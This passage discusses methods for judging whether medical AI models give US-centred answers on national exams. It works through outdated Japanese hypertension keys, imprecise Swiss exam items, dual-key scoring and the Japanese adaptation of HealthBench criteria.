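A high kappa doesn't make an attribution correct, because raters who trained in the same country and read the same persuasive explanation can make the same mistake. In the Chinese radiation oncology study, two specialists agreed closely, yet the seminoma dose they attributed to foreign guidelines doesn't match American guidance. They could have caught the mismatch only by looking up the foreign guideline.

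### A short coding procedure

1. Tag every item before anyone sees the model's answers, and record the letter of the US-matching distractor. Someone who already knows that the model chose C may go looking for an American guideline that supports C. Choose the comparison items and the expected rate of matches at this stage too.
2. Count the matches from the letters alone. This step needs no judgement about causes.
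3. Hide the model's name, its developer and the prompt from the raters, and shuffle the answers. A rater who knows that an American company made the model may expect American mistakes. Afolabi and colleagues took similar precautions when doctors rated answers to patients' questions.
4. Have two raters label the cause of each error separately, and calculate kappa before they discuss their disagreements. For every error attributed to American practice, they should cite the American and the local guideline, with the year and the relevant passage. They should also note whether the answer fits an older local guideline or another country's.
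5. Allow "undetermined" as a label. Without it, raters have to guess when the model gives no explanation, or when several causes fit equally well.
6. Report every error in the denominator, including those that nobody could classify, which the radiation oncology team left out of its percentages.

For the invented Polish exam, a report might state that the model missed 16 of 40 divergent items and that 12 of its wrong answers matched American practice, compared with 8 expected from candidates' choices. The raters might attribute 5 of those 12 to American practice and 2 to reasoning errors, and leave 5 undetermined.

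## When the model and the answer key disagree, which is wrong?

The model is usually wrong, but some answer keys are out of date, and some questions are too vague to have a single correct answer. Others don't name the country, even though the answer depends on it. In any of these cases, a model can lose a mark for an answer that a careful doctor would defend, and that answer may happen to match American practice.

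### A Japanese key that went out of date

Suppose an item from February 2025 describes a 78-year-old man who takes amlodipine and comes to the clinic on his own. His blood pressure is 136/78 mmHg. He has no diabetes, kidney disease or cardiovascular disease, and he takes no drugs to prevent blood clots. The keyed answer is to leave his treatment unchanged. His target under the 2019 Japanese guideline was below 140/90 mmHg, according to *Blood pressure status, JSH 2019-based control rate, and associated factors*.

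The key was out of date six months after the exam. In July 2025, the Japanese Society of Hypertension announced that it would publish the first revision of its treatment guidelines in six years on 29 August, according to Pharma Japan's *Japan Hypertension Society to Release Revised Treatment Guidelines in August* (2025). The new target is below 130/80, so the man now needs stronger treatment. A model that recommends stronger treatment in 2026 is marked wrong. Its answer counts as a US-matching error because the American target is also below 130/80, but it agrees with current Japanese practice.

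A second item can help to separate the two explanations. Japan adopted the lower target but kept 140/90 as the threshold for diagnosis.

| Guideline | Treated 78-year-old at 136/78 | Untreated 50-year-old at 134/84 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan 2019 | Leave treatment unchanged | No hypertension |
| Japan 2025 | Strengthen treatment | No hypertension |
| United States 2025 | Strengthen treatment | Stage 1 hypertension |

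A model that has learned the new Japanese edition should miss only the first item, while one that follows American practice should miss both. Several such pairs would be stronger evidence than one.

A model's training cutoff can also help. If it is June 2025, the model can't have learned the new Japanese edition, but it may have learned the evidence behind it. Nozato, Nohara-Shitama and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting a systolic blood pressure of <130 mmHg is beneficial in adults*, reviewed the trials for the Japanese society. In four trials with 3,634 patients aged 75 or over, those with a target below 130 had 39% fewer cardiovascular events and 28% fewer deaths, with no increase in serious adverse events. The effect on cardiovascular events varied considerably between trials. A model could recommend stronger treatment because of these trials without following any country's guideline.

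Small details in the item matter too. *Risk management of cardiovascular disease in older patients with diabetes* reports that the 2025 edition is less strict for frail patients. For those who need help to get to the clinic, doctors start from a systolic target below 140 and adjust it for other illnesses, so if the man came with a carer, the old key could still be correct.

The February 2025 key is still the right one for comparing a model with the people who sat that exam, but checking whether the model's advice is safe to follow today requires the 2025 guideline. The tag for a divergent item should therefore list both the local guideline in force on the exam date and any newer edition.

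### Three imprecise Swiss questions

In the Swiss study, the reviewers found faulty items by reading the models' explanations. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had missed 20 different questions between them, and the reviewers judged three of these not precise enough. The full set of 114 may contain more faulty questions, because nobody reviewed the ones that both models answered correctly, and a model's answer can match a faulty key.

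*Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* presents one of the three, the question described earlier about an additional vaccine for a four-year-old with eczema. The keyed answer, chickenpox, dates from before 2023. Switzerland has since added the chickenpox vaccine to its infant schedule, so a fully vaccinated boy has already had it, and none of the five options is correct any more.

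Both the answer key and GPT-4o were wrong. GPT-4o correctly rejected the chickenpox vaccine because the boy should have had it as a baby. But it then chose the influenza vaccine, partly based on the false claim that influenza vaccination reduces bacterial skin infections.

The Swiss team suggests using models' explanations to check exam questions before candidates see them, with experts making the final decision. The chickenpox question supports both parts of that proposal. GPT-4o's explanation led the reviewers to notice that the key was outdated, but the explanation did not mention that the question had no correct answer.

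### Questions that don't name the country

Unlike the chickenpox question, which mentions the Swiss schedule, the question about the two-year-old's seizure doesn't mention Switzerland. The answer key assumes that the family doctor can see him the same day, and the reviewers comment that the question "cannot be answered internationally".

Swiss candidates know which country they are in, but a model that receives only the text has to guess, and German could equally point to Germany or Austria. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* makes the same point about Spanish: the person asking could be a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. Sometimes knowing the language is enough, as with osteoporosis, where the German-speaking countries share a guideline that estimates fracture risk from many more variables than the American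 one. It isn't enough for vaccines, because each country has its own schedule.

Translation removes even this clue. According to the same review, the test collections MedExpQA and CasiMedicos translate a Spanish medical exam into other languages but keep the Spanish doctors' answers as the correct ones in every language. If a model reads an English version that doesn't mention Spain and gives the American answer, the fault lies mostly with whoever took the question out of its setting, because the original examiners wrote it for people who knew they were in Spain.

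### Should the answer depend on where the patient lives?

Researchers disagree about whether a model *should* give different answers in different places. The review calls the two positions consistency and adaptation.

Supporters of consistency argue that medical facts don't change with the language of the question, so when two answers differ, one is usually worse. Their best evidence comes from differences that no local guideline would justify. In one study the review describes, GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatizing answers about mental illness in Chinese than in English, and underestimated how severe a person's depression was.

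Supporters of adaptation reply that patients need advice they can act on. The review cites a chatbot that gives Indian women information on sexual and reproductive health in local languages. When researchers graded the chatbot with HealthBench's criteria, it lost points because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice left out an American federal law.

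The review also includes a survey that asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the two positions. Among those working in medicine, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States chose consistency. Only the German figure differed significantly from an even split. Anthropologists clearly preferred adaptation in all three countries, and language technology researchers were divided.

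The survey is of limited help with exams because it asked about language, not location. Its second option was that answers should follow the medical practices of the culture the question's language belongs to. Someone who thinks a Spanish speaker in Texas should get American advice would find neither option quite right. Eight of the 44 relevant comments objected that language and culture differ, and another 13 wanted the explanation to change but the medical content to stay the same. The review also found no study of which approach is better for patients.

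Both positions are easier to judge on particular items. In the seizure question, the answers differ because resources differ. A doctor in Bern and a doctor in a town without same-day appointments could agree about the boy's condition and his need for an examination that day, but the first would see him at the practice and the second would send him to a hospital. A supporter of consistency can accept both answers because they follow from the same rule, that someone should examine him that day at the nearest place that can. Differences in how common a disease is often work the same way. The World Health Organization advises giving BCG at birth where tuberculosis is common, and this single rule leads to different answers in India and Britain. On items like these, the dispute mostly disappears once the question describes the setting.

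Experts can read the same evidence differently. Take a 50-year-old at low cardiovascular risk whose blood pressure is still 134/84 after six months of diet and exercise. Under the American guideline, a drug is reasonable, while European guidelines reserve drugs in this range for people at high risk, according to the European Renal Association's commentary on the 2025 AHA/ACC guideline. The drug would have the same effect on this patient in Chicago and Madrid, which favours giving the same answer in both cities. But a model that did so would still have to follow one of the guidelines, and if it chose by how often each appears in its training data, it would probably choose the American one.

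A model that adapts to local practice would give the Spanish answer in Spain. That is right for a Spanish exam, which tests whether a candidate can practise under Spanish rules. A patient who asks the same question should be told that experts disagree, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't allow that answer. For exam scoring, the case for adapting is therefore stronger than the case against it, provided the exam's country is clear from the prompt.

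### How to score a doubtful item

Researchers who want to keep divergent items can score them against two keys, one local and one American. In the invented Polish exam from the previous section, the model gave the Polish answer to 24 of 40 divergent items, the American answer to 12 and some other answer to 4, so it would score 60% on the Polish key and 30% on the American one. Adding the scores would be a mistake, because a model that ignored Polish practice could then get full marks. The same method works for an outdated key, with one key based on the old local guidelines and the other on the new ones.

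Writing a second answer key takes a clinician's time. It's less work to add the country to the question, and the date if the guidance has changed, with a sentence such as "This patient lives in Japan, and it is February 2025." This is fair, since human candidates know both facts. But real users often forget to say where they live, so it is worth running the questions without the country too, to see how the model answers when it's missing.

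Evaluations should also report results separately for questions on which American and local practice differ, because a high overall score can hide cases where the model gave the American answer. According to the review, no medical benchmark yet separates questions whose answer may vary by country from those that should have the same answer everywhere.

Items that no longer have a correct answer need to be revised or removed, as the Swiss team recommends. The chickenpox question could probably be fixed by adding that the boy missed that vaccine as a baby. Removing items is quicker, but a researcher who deletes every item on which countries disagree also deletes the items that could reveal American influence.

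### What Japanese doctors changed in HealthBench

Hisada and colleagues show how much work revision can involve. Their 79 HealthBench consultations came with 1,030 grading criteria, each adding or deducting points. GPT-5.5 translated the criteria and then drafted Japanese versions, using web searches and citing its sources. For each criterion, a specialist chose the draft or the plain translation, or wrote a new version. Two other doctors then checked the result without knowing who or what had written it.

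The final version has 1,022 criteria. Language models compared it with the plain translation and sorted the changes by reason.

| Change from the plain translation | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Adapted to Japanese health care | 335 |
| None | 240 |
| Wording only | 231 |
| Reason unclear, because the models disagreed | 148 |
| General improvement, such as correcting an error | 58 |
| New criterion | 10 |

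About a third of the criteria needed changes specific to Japan. In some, the doctors replaced American crisis lines with a Japanese service, or an insurer's list of approved clinics with the screening that Japanese towns and employers offer. Not all of the foreign assumptions were American. One criterion, for a chest pain consultation originally in Brazilian Portuguese, required the model to give Brazil's emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers from 18 models met it. After the doctors changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the same answers did. The score for one unchanged answer by Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84 out of 1.

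The average scores showed little of this. Across all the consultations, the models gained only 0.027 points on average, and their ranking barely changed. A researcher who looked only at the ranking might have concluded that translation was good enough.

The specialists accepted the model's draft for 81% of the criteria and wrote 4% from scratch. The two reviewing doctors then checked 1,020 criteria, and at least one of them asked for changes to 65. Five of the 1,020 still contained foreign assumptions, though all five looked Japanese at first glance. The mistakes included naming a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question, leaving the foreign institution next to the Japanese one, and grouping drugs as doctors do abroad.

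The reviewers noticed only five such assumptions, but they may have missed others, because a specialist had already approved the text and a criterion that looks Japanese is easy to accept. Many of the 1,020 also had no national content, so the error rate among the rest must be higher than 0.5%.

About a third of the problems the reviewers raised came from HealthBench itself, not from translation or adaptation. One set of criteria gave 7 points for suggesting that a breastfeeding woman on an antidepressant might split or skip a dose, and deducted 10 for recommending this without first consulting her psychiatrist. Another deducted 8 points for telling someone what to do while waiting for an ambulance. This is good advice, so a model that lost those points had not made an error.

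The team budgeted an hour of doctors' time for each consultation and paid about 11,000 yen. Some of that work will need repeating, because the criteria now include the 2025 Japanese hypertension guideline and the 2026 rules on catch-up HPV vaccination.
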